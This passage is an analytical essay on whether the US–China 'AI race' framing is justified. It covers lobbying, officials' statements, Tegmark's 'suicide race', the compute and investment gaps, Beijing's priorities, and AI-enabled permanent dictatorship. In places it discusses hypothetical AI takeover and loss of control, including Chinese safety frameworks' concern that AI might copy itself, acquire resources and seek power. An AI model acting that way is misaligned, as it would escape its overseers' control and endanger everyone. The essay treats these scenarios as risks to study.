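Companies also used the argument to win contracts. Scale AI and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

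Companies and politicians both told this story, and it may have started with the companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development with American values and several senators then did the same. That order suggests that the witnesses persuaded the senators, but it doesn't prove it, because witnesses open most hearings. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how the companies at first focused their announcements on benefits for all of humanity and on safety risks, but over about two years increasingly described a contest that one side had to lose.

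*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race framing has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. Its examples include Senator Cruz's remark that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" without burdening developers with European-style rules. Democrats have used similar language. When Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, launched his AI framework in 2023, he said innovation had to be "our north star".

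All this shows that the companies had a motive to exaggerate the threat, but the threat could still be real. Companies that sell burglar alarms also profit from fear of a real threat. The research shows what companies said and what they later received, but not what Congress and the Pentagon would have done if the companies had kept quiet.

Companies with opposite interests also describe AI as a competition with China. Anthropic cites China as a reason to tighten export controls on chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The Biden administration probably would not have responded with controls that cost Nvidia sales if the competition had been invented to enrich American companies.

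Some of the officials who shaped those controls came from the study of existential risk. *WIRED* traced the key work to a small group that included Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny. Matheny had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which also published *Racing to the Precipice*. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that an early concern with preventing the misuse of AI in general became a concern with China in particular around 2021 and 2022. People with sincere concerns seem to have helped create the race story, alongside people with commercial interests.

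The critics have interests too. Hyams sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI regulation. Transformer discloses in its article that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also funded RAND and other organisations that it credits with influencing Biden's policy.

The race story could do harm even if everyone who tells it is sincere. Werner and Ó hÉigeartaigh both fear that talk of a race might help to start one. The Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens with a line about global dominance, during an AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2025. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, recalls a Chinese participant saying that the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is one person's recollection of one remark, but it is an example of what Werner and Ó hÉigeartaigh fear.

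### What American officials say about winning

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Leading Republicans responded by pointing to China.

Senator Cruz spoke first, on 10 September. His remark about preferring American killer robots got most of the attention, but El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* reports his reasons at length. He said that the Chinese were going at full speed without safety limits, and that most technology leaders put the United States only about six months ahead. He said that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months and take a large lead, and Americans would lack the tools to defend themselves. He added that there had to be a balance.

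On a trip to Ireland three days later, President Trump said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", as reported in Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, according to CBS News, he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

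House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government regulates AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, saying that the United States would "lose our edge to China". He said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). But he had already acknowledged a need for some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and he expected Trump and President Xi to make commitments to one another, though he rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

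Cruz and Johnson both warned about a complete stop, but Amodei wanted slower progress with the American lead preserved, so their warnings mostly didn't address his proposal. The second step of the critics' argument is an objection to Johnson's alternative of letting companies slow down by themselves. If the companies are racing each other, each has reason to wait for the others to slow down first, and several had just said they wanted everyone to slow down together.

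The officials also mean different things by winning. Hyams calls the China argument "a self-serving con" and points out that the same administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which would be odd if it feared a Chinese superintelligence. A more charitable explanation is that the sales serve a different goal. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips abroad helps with that. Losing that contest would mean losing a market, which is serious but nowhere near an existential catastrophe, so winning it can't justify a risk of extinction.

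Trump's slogan also assumes that the winner stays in charge. On the day Cruz gave his interview, Trump was asked about dangerous robots and said that the United States would always have something to stop them.

### Why winning might be worth nothing

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejected that assumption in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He was responding to the "entente" strategy that Amodei had described earlier that year. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, deny its adversaries advanced chips, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support, until even its worst adversaries decided they were better off not competing. Amodei hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991",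 in which democracy's apparent victory at the end of the Cold War would become permanent.

Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides are ruined if either one builds AGI, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gains an advantage over its rival. He expects this outcome because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Most safety training, he says, teaches models not to say harmful things, which is different from teaching them not to have harmful goals. He also notes that the leading companies spend much less on control than on capability.

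Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thinks a company is lying if it says it has a plan but must hide it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would still be much better off if the winner could control its AGI, and so would have every reason to share the plan. This doesn't quite follow, since a company that expected to win might keep a real plan secret for commercial reasons. But that secrecy is at least hard to reconcile with a strong fear of extinction.

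How far his conclusion holds depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of its AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values a future under its own superintelligence at 1, a future under its rival's at 0.3, and an AI takeover at 0. It has a 90% chance of finishing first if it races and a 50% chance if it slows down. Slowing down also adds five percentage points to the chance that the winner, whichever country it is, keeps control.

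- If that chance rises from 5% to 10%, racing is worth about 0.05 and slowing down about 0.07.
- If it rises from 90% to 95%, racing is worth about 0.84 and slowing down about 0.62.

The country should slow down in the first case and race in the second, even though the gain in safety is the same in both. Tegmark thinks the world resembles the first case. Amodei agreed with him that machines smarter than people could take over, but expected to keep control of them. Much of their disagreement about China is therefore about how hard AI is to control.

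Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, but they would not allow AGI until its developer could show in numbers how likely the system was to fail, as makers of jet engines already do. Countries already set standards for drugs and aircraft to protect their own citizens, without waiting for a treaty. He thinks the United States and China could do the same for AI and then press other countries to follow.

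The line between a tool and AGI isn't clear. A company could spend years improving a program that helps with AI research without any single version being obviously AGI. A commenter on the essay argues that the United States needs an agreement and can't just refuse to race, because Americans would still die if it stayed out of a suicide race and China finished it.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues that the supposed AI arms race may not be an arms race. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), she makes much the same point as Tegmark, that one side can win an ordinary arms race but the eventual winner of this one may be the AI. She returned to the subject three years later because people kept replying that companies and countries were obviously racing.

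*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but they wouldn't be in a chess tournament, and their strategy would be a mistake. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI quickly doesn't show that doing so is in their interest, even if they are entirely selfish.

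She compares AI developers to cities that are each rushing to haul a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so what other cities are doing is a poor reason for a city to bring in the biggest horse.

People use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and giving up on an agreement, on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both justifications assume that the countries face the incentives of a race. If they face the incentives of the assurance game instead, a rival might stop once it understood the danger.

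Grace's wooden horse comparison leaves out that an AI that escaped in one country could harm people in every country. Soldiers hidden in the horse would sack only the city that let them in, but a country that chose not to build dangerous AI still wouldn't be safe from a rival's. This makes a rival's haste more frightening than the comparison suggests, and it also gives each country a stronger reason to persuade the others not to build such AI.

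The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It argues that in a strict winner-takes-all contest, states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they see certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse, and so accept the risk of ruin as a "cost of doing business". This is a prediction about how governments would behave, so it doesn't refute Grace's claim that racing would be a mistake. But it implies that even if Grace is right about the incentives, governments won't slow down unless they come to agree.

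### Would an American slowdown slow China?

Even if the US government accepted Tegmark's argument, the effect of its restraint would depend on how much China relies on American progress.

Hyams says that much of the innovation at Chinese AI companies has come from distilling American models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes a wider "rubber-band dynamic", in which publicly downloadable models repeatedly close the gap to the frontier within months. It predicts that the future of the race will depend on a contest between companies that protect their best models and others that try to replicate them cheaply.

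Chinese companies could trail American ones by a steady several months either because they are copying or because they are working independently at the same speed and started later. To tell which, one would need to see what Chinese companies did when there was nothing new to copy, but American companies have never stopped for long enough.

Suppose American companies gain 12 points a year on some scale of capability, and Chinese companies stay six months behind by copying them. Without copying, the Chinese companies would advance more slowly. The table shows what would happen if the American companies slowed down and the Chinese companies always either copied or worked independently, whichever was faster. The numbers are invented.

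| American speed | Chinese speed without copying | Who leads | Eventual speed of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 4 points a year | The United States, still by six months | 6 points a year |
| 6 points a year | 9 points a year | China, after 18 months | 9 points a year |
| 0 (a complete halt) | 4 points a year | China, after six months | 4 points a year |

In all three cases, American restraint ends up slowing the frontier. But it can't slow Chinese companies below the speed they could manage alone, and if the Americans go slower than that, they eventually lose the lead. Cruz's warning about six months is correct for a complete halt, the third case, but wrong for a moderate slowdown in which Chinese companies still depend on copying.

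The example also shows why measures against distillation could help with a slowdown. If American companies could prevent all copying, Chinese companies would advance only 4 or 9 points a year, and the Americans could slow to the same speed without losing any of their lead. But slowing further would no longer slow China. Hyams's claim that China would slow down with the United States is true only as long as distillation works.

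China also has its own reasons to advance, including economic growth and an ageing population. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that President Xi told the country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies as early as October 2018. Chinese leaders may not want to slow down just because the Americans have. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Chinese government regards calls for a slower pace as an American attempt to assert technological dominance, and has rejected them. China could respond to an American slowdown by spending more on chips and research, which would raise the speed that matters in the table.

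If the United States stopped developing frontier AI altogether, the work could also move to a third country. Researchers and investors can leave, and a government with cheap energy and access to chips might welcome them. That country would probably start with fewer AI safety specialists and less experience overseeing powerful systems. If it were less careful than the United States, the danger could be greater even if progress were slower.

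The weakest step in the critics' argument is the last, that American restraint would slow the whole field. It depends on how fast Chinese companies could advance on their own, which nobody has measured, and on how Beijing would react. The claim is much more plausible for a moderate slowdown than for a halt. A moderate slowdown could leave the United States ahead even if China kept moving as fast as it could, and it would show how much Chinese companies had relied on American work.

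## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

If American companies slowed down, the outcome would depend on how fast China could develop AI alone and how fast it wanted to. People often answer both questions by saying that China is in "the AI race", which can mean at least three things. A country can race to build the world's most capable model, to get AI into more factories, hospitals and offices than any other country, or to make its own advanced chips so that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

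A country could lead in using AI, or make all its own chips, without coming near superintelligence. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays needs a cheap, reliable model, not one that can do original research. Only the contest for the most capable model leads directly to the dangers of losing control or of a decisive strategic advantage. But the three goals affect each other. Chips that China makes for independence could later train a frontier model, and using chips to run existing models leaves fewer for training.

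### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, puts the American lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also think they trail by months or more, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

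In September, President Trump claimed a longer lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He gave no source, and he had a reason to choose a high number because he was explaining why he didn't want to share American technology.

Even the careful estimates are incomplete. Outsiders can only test models they have access to, and in April Anthropic gave its powerful Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. A lead measured on public models would exclude a system like that. Distillation may also make the Chinese models look more capable than they are, since a model trained on another's answers could do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar work.

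The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic quotes an analysis of the production plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. By its estimate, the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia makes that year, falling to 2% in 2027. The percentage could halve without Huawei producing less, for example if Nvidia doubled its output while Huawei's stayed the same.

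Those percentages compare two manufacturers, not two countries. They don't account for the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which would widen the American lead, or for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use, which would narrow it. Some of those Nvidia chips are smuggled. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Others are in data centres in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on chips that are banned from sale to China. Another study that Anthropic cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

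It's a little surprising that Chinese models are so close to American ones. If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold every year, a country with a tenth as much would need about 20 months to reach its rival's current level. Chinese companies seem to be much closer than that. They may be putting a larger share of their chips into a few models, finding more efficient methods, or copying. Anthropic credits Chinese talent but thinks the gap is small mostly because of distillation and loopholes in the export controls. It also wants the US government to act against both, and it competes with the companies it accuses, so its account needs some independent support.

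CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. If renting these chips has kept Chinese companies close behind American ones, and the rules work, Chinese models should start to fall further behind in 2027.

The difference in investment is larger still. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of about 23 to 1, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These figures exclude what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own data centres, and what the Chinese state spends. Anthropic says that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips over the years. Even if the state had added $50 billion in 2025 alone, which is probably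 an overestimate, the Chinese total would still have been less than a quarter of the American private figure.

China probably can't build a superintelligence first unless American companies stop or its own researchers find a method that needs far fewer chips, but it might well build one second. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who judges that China is behind "but not by years". Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building nuclear weapons.

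The second country to build superintelligence may still pose a serious risk of losing control of it. Suppose an American company built a superintelligence, kept control of it and used it only for medical research. If a Chinese company built another eight months later and lost control of it, the Chinese system could still cause a catastrophe unless the American one could prevent or contain it. A short American lead therefore makes the first dangerous system more likely to be American, but it doesn't make Chinese carelessness harmless.

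### What Beijing is spending its effort on

The Chinese government's best-known AI policy, the "AI+" plan, aims mostly to spread the use of AI in industry, science, public services and daily life. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. It set a goal of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models much like today's.

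An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, likewise finds China less focused on large frontier models than on "wiring intelligence into the physical economy at scale". It leaves open whether China does this "by choice or by necessity". Many Chinese technologists and officials now argue that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, aren't the most strategic path. The analysis calls this argument self-serving, because China is short of the chips such models need.

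Anthropic considers AI+ part of the competition. If China adopted slightly weaker models faster and more widely than the democracies adopted theirs, it could gain economic and military advantages that outweighed the gap in model quality. That is a reasonable worry about national power, but it's different from the worry that China will build superintelligence.

Beijing's willingness to forgo advanced chips is better evidence that it isn't in a hurry. In December 2025, Trump announced that his administration would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, as Brookings recounts. Chinese officials were reluctant to let their companies buy it. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away, and that whoever owned it would rule the world, would surely have taken every H200 it could get. Beijing seems to have cared more about keeping customers for Chinese chipmakers. Washington was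 willing to sell the chips, so neither government acted here as though it believed in a race to superintelligence.

Beijing wants to stop depending on American chips, but it still wants access to them until it can. An executive at a Chinese cloud computing company described the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China as "huge, really huge", according to Anthropic, and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's efforts to make its own. When Washington restricted remote access to its chips in November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that stopping a spiral of further export controls was "very important for China".

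Chinese courts have ruled in favour of workers whose employers dismissed them because AI could do their jobs. People sometimes cite these rulings, probably rightly, as a sign that China puts social stability ahead of rapid automation. But they are very weak evidence about whether China is racing to build superintelligence, because a government could protect office workers from dismissal and train an enormous model at the same time.

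The military evidence suggests that China is racing, but it has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. PLA strategists hope that AI will help them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. These purchases show that the PLA wants to use existing AI. Coordinating a swarm of drones doesn't require superintelligence, and other militaries buy AI for the same purposes.

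State spending on chips is harder to interpret. Beijing launched its main chip fund and its "Made in China 2025" industrial strategy years before the United States restricted chip sales in 2022, and before Washington was talking about a race to AGI. It had other reasons to want its own chips, since cars, phones and missiles all need them. But if China succeeded, it would remove the main obstacle to building the most capable models, whatever its original reason.

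### What the laboratories want

Some Chinese companies have much more ambitious goals than those of AI+. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025. An NBC News report that October, summarised in CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), treated this as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

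By late 2026, Chinese executives were also openly discussing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

The same post suggests that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but haven't really absorbed the idea that it might far exceed them (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). This is one observer's impression, but if it is right, a company could start building a superintelligence without meaning to. The usual argument for how superintelligence arrives starts with automating AI research, which a company can do simply to make a better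 product.

The impression fits what engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint. Some of them consider the apocalypse a first-world problem, because their own systems seem too primitive to threaten anyone's existence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gives two explanations for the lack of worry. People at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their systems are more advanced, and Chinese researchers don't have the same habit of evaluating how their work will affect society. Chinese engineers should become more worried as their models improve if the main reason is that their systems are less advanced, but they may not if it is the difference in habits.

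None of this shows what the Chinese state wants. American founders also announced they were building superintelligence long before Washington had a policy on it. But a Chinese founder depends more on official goodwill and could hardly pursue AGI in public for years if Beijing strongly objected.

### Xi's warnings and the refusal to slow down

Chinese officials have taken the risk of losing control of AI seriously for longer than many Americans realise. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this concern through official documents. In September 2024, an AI safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, acknowledged that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.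 A commentary on the regulator's website said a new principle in that edition was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

The 2026 edition came out on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. It said that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction "may exceed human anticipation and control", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Amodei cited the same tendency as a reason for caution. The Chinese warnings began two years earlier, so they can't just be a reply to the American debate.

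Xi Jinping himself warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, as CBS News reported, and told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

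The strongest warning appeared a few days before that meeting, in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*. The article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it didn't call for anyone to slow down. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers think the article reflects only the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

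Beijing has rejected calls to slow down. *China Daily* called Amodei's proposal, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed, a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In an article published the day before the new safety framework, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

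Amodei had paired his proposed slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could think superintelligence was dangerous and still refuse to help keep China permanently behind. The Chinese reaction therefore doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an equal slowdown. Trump wasn't offering one, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

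The refusal also fits Roussel and colleagues' race model, in which the state that is behind has more reason to keep racing than the leader does. One would expect a country that is moderately worried and some months behind to refuse.

Chinese officials also seem more confident than many American researchers that they can manage the danger. CNA reports that policymakers in China have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that can be governed through technical standards, regulation and state oversight. But Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has warned in a paper that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day", according to CBS News. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts mostly agree on what the risks are but differ in how they frame and rank them.

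Chinese officials don't always mean the same thing by "control" as an AI researcher would. Chen warned that AI could threaten the Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to China's intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind". He listed faked videos, psychological manipulation and biased algorithms as the dangers of AI. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he proposed faster lawmaking, firmer central leadership by the Party, less dependence on foreign technology, and a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time.

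A system that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control, so the two fears can lead to the same caution. But an obedient AI that made the Party stronger would calm Chen's fear without addressing the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

### One set of facts, two readings

Most of this evidence is consistent with two opposite conclusions, and people who follow Chinese AI policy closely are divided between them. Some think China prioritizes growth, stability and secure supplies and has little interest in superintelligence. Others think it is behind and is building the base it needs to catch up.

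| Evidence | If China has other priorities | If China is preparing to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| AI+ sets targets for use | Growth and public services matter most | Wide use brings in money, data and skilled engineers for later models |
| Officials were reluctant to buy H200 chips | The best model isn't urgent | Chinese chipmakers need customers before they can match Nvidia |
| Leaders warn about losing control | They would rather avoid superintelligence | They want influence over the rules while they are behind |
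| Beijing rejects a slowdown | Slower AI would mean slower growth | A slowdown would preserve the American lead |
| Companies aim for AGI | Founders don't make state policy | The state tolerates the goal because it shares it |

Evidence can separate two explanations only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that China has other priorities and that it is preparing to catch up. She judges that China would have had an 80% chance of adopting something like AI+ if it had other priorities, and a 60% chance if it were preparing to catch up. Learning of the plan should raise her estimate that China has other priorities from 50% to only about 57%. Suppose she then learned that Beijing had secretly gathered most of the country's best chips for a single training run. If she gave that a 10% chance under the first explanation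 and a 60% chance under the second, her estimate should fall to about 18%. These percentages are made up, but they show why one revealing fact could outweigh many policy documents.

The most useful evidence would be how China uses chips once it has plenty. For now, a shortage forces Chinese companies into choices that may look like preferences. The shortage could ease if Huawei's production improved, or if Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, as he suggested in November. If China used the new chips mainly for hospitals, factories and cheap services, that would suggest it had meant what it said about AI+. If Beijing merged the country's leading laboratories, or directed most of the chips into a few giant training runs and into automating AI research, that would look much more like a race to superintelligence. A project of that size would be hard to hide completely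 because it would need so many data centres and so much electricity.

A change in what Chinese companies publish would be weaker evidence. Anthropic notes that some of them now keep their best models to themselves instead of releasing them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. That could mean that the state has begun to regard the models as strategic secrets, or that the companies want to make money.

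Washington could learn more about whether China is racing to build superintelligence by offering Beijing an equal slowdown that both sides could verify. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, dismisses the belief that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down as "complete BS". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is more cautious, and told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or grand agreement might not be the right way to approach Chinese companies and officials. Both know the Chinese AI industry well, but an actual offer would give much better evidence than either opinion. A refusal might only mean that Beijing doubted the United States would keep its side of the bargain, but if China accepted and then allowed inspections, that would be hard to explain if it were determined to build superintelligence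 first.

So far, the public evidence shows Chinese companies pursuing AGI and the Chinese state pursuing chips and widespread use of AI. It doesn't show a state programme to build superintelligence. The H200 episode suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress on models for the sake of independence. But these are China's priorities while it is short of chips, and a government can change its priorities much faster than it can build a chip industry. If China completes that industry, it could then pursue superintelligence even if it has no plan to do so now.

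## If AI obeys its owners, would Chinese control be worse than American?

China's priorities may change once it has enough chips, so it matters what its government could do with a superintelligence that obeys its owners, and whether American control would be any better. Tegmark would reject the assumption of obedience, because he expects nobody to be in control. But most people who fear Chinese AI accept it, and they argue that AI could both make the Communist Party's rule at home permanent and extend that rule to other countries.

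### How a dictatorship could become permanent

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other officers led the troops in, and a court-martial sent Xu to prison. In Romania that December, the army changed sides, and President Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital the same day.

One refusal makes others likelier. A colonel who expects everyone else to obey will probably obey too, but if he expects a mutiny, he doesn't want to be the last loyal officer. That is why a regime can look solid for decades and collapse in a week. AI could remove this weakness in stages:

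1. Surveillance finds opponents before they find each other. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, thinks a powerful system could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.
2. Armed drones take over from soldiers and police, so nobody has to agree to shoot.
3. AI takes over from officials, who could otherwise leak documents, lose files or go on strike.
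4. If AI and robots also do most of the work in the economy, the ruler no longer needs his subjects' labour or taxes, and even a general strike wouldn't hurt him.

Parts of the first stage exist today. The others need much better robots and much more reliable AI.

That leaves the ruler's own death. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet and Chinese regimes survived their founders, but the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan concludes, in extracts he published on Econlib (2005), that "succession is the key to longevity".

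Successors lose faith partly because they can see how people live elsewhere. Boris Yeltsin wrote that a visit to a Houston supermarket in 1989 filled him with despair for the Soviet people. A regime could shield its future leaders from foreign influences, but then it would fall behind its rivals.

Caplan sees two ways for a dictator to escape this dilemma. One is technology that solves the succession problem. In its summary of his argument, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours mentions treatments that would greatly extend leaders' lives, and adds that better lie detectors could weed out any official who wasn't a true believer. The other is a world government, which would leave no freer country to envy or compete with. Caplan therefore warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely.

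AI could solve the succession problem more directly, since software doesn't die. But if it obeys whoever holds the office, the next leader can order it to empty the prison camps, much as Stalin's successors released prisoners from the Gulag. To make his policies outlast him, a dictator would need an AI that refuses some of his successors' orders, and he would have to trust it not to start refusing his own.

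Permanence is also hard to achieve. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has even odds of falling within 35 years, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about one in 600 million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07%. Ending revolts alone wouldn't be nearly enough, because AI would have to cut the combined risk from revolts, coups, wars and disloyal successors to about a thirtieth of what it had been.

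On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk of truly perpetual totalitarianism much lower, and a later edition puts the risk of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These are guesses, and none is specifically about AI or China. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, also counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it eventually ends.

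Technology can also make a government easier to overthrow. Ord notes that the internet and encryption have given rebels new tools. If a government replaced its officials with software, anyone who broke into that software would control the whole state. A minister planning a coup might then need help from only two engineers, rather than the support of thirty generals.

### From a lead in AI to power over other countries

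A dictatorship confined to China would still face foreign armies and the example set by other countries, so the argument works only if the dictatorship could dominate those countries. Amodei imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He writes that if only one country's military had this, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice. He also fears that the lead would widen by itself until nobody could catch up.

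He considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter any conqueror. He replies that a powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country so gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, that there would never be an obvious moment to retaliate. He doesn't claim to know that any of this is feasible, but he argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. Another objection is that countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences, but he thinks these would work only if the defenders had AI about as good as the attacker's.

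Bauschard considers this sort of reasoning incomplete. In September, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks what China would lead in. One country might have better hackers while another has better robots, and either advantage might disappear with the next model release. He thinks the real danger would be a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

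Recent history supports him on small leads. An American lead of about seven months hasn't allowed Washington to dictate to Beijing. But the models behind that lead couldn't design new weapons by themselves. If a later system could do ten years of military research in seven months, the same lead might matter much more.

Bauschard's emphasis on factories also partly weakens his argument. China makes most of the world's small drones, so with better software for controlling them, it could probably field a large force faster than the United States could. If industrial capacity determines who wins wars, a modest Chinese lead in AI might be more dangerous than an equal American one.

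A government that is brutal at home and able to dominate other countries does not necessarily want to dominate them. The forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds Amodei's argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's repression.

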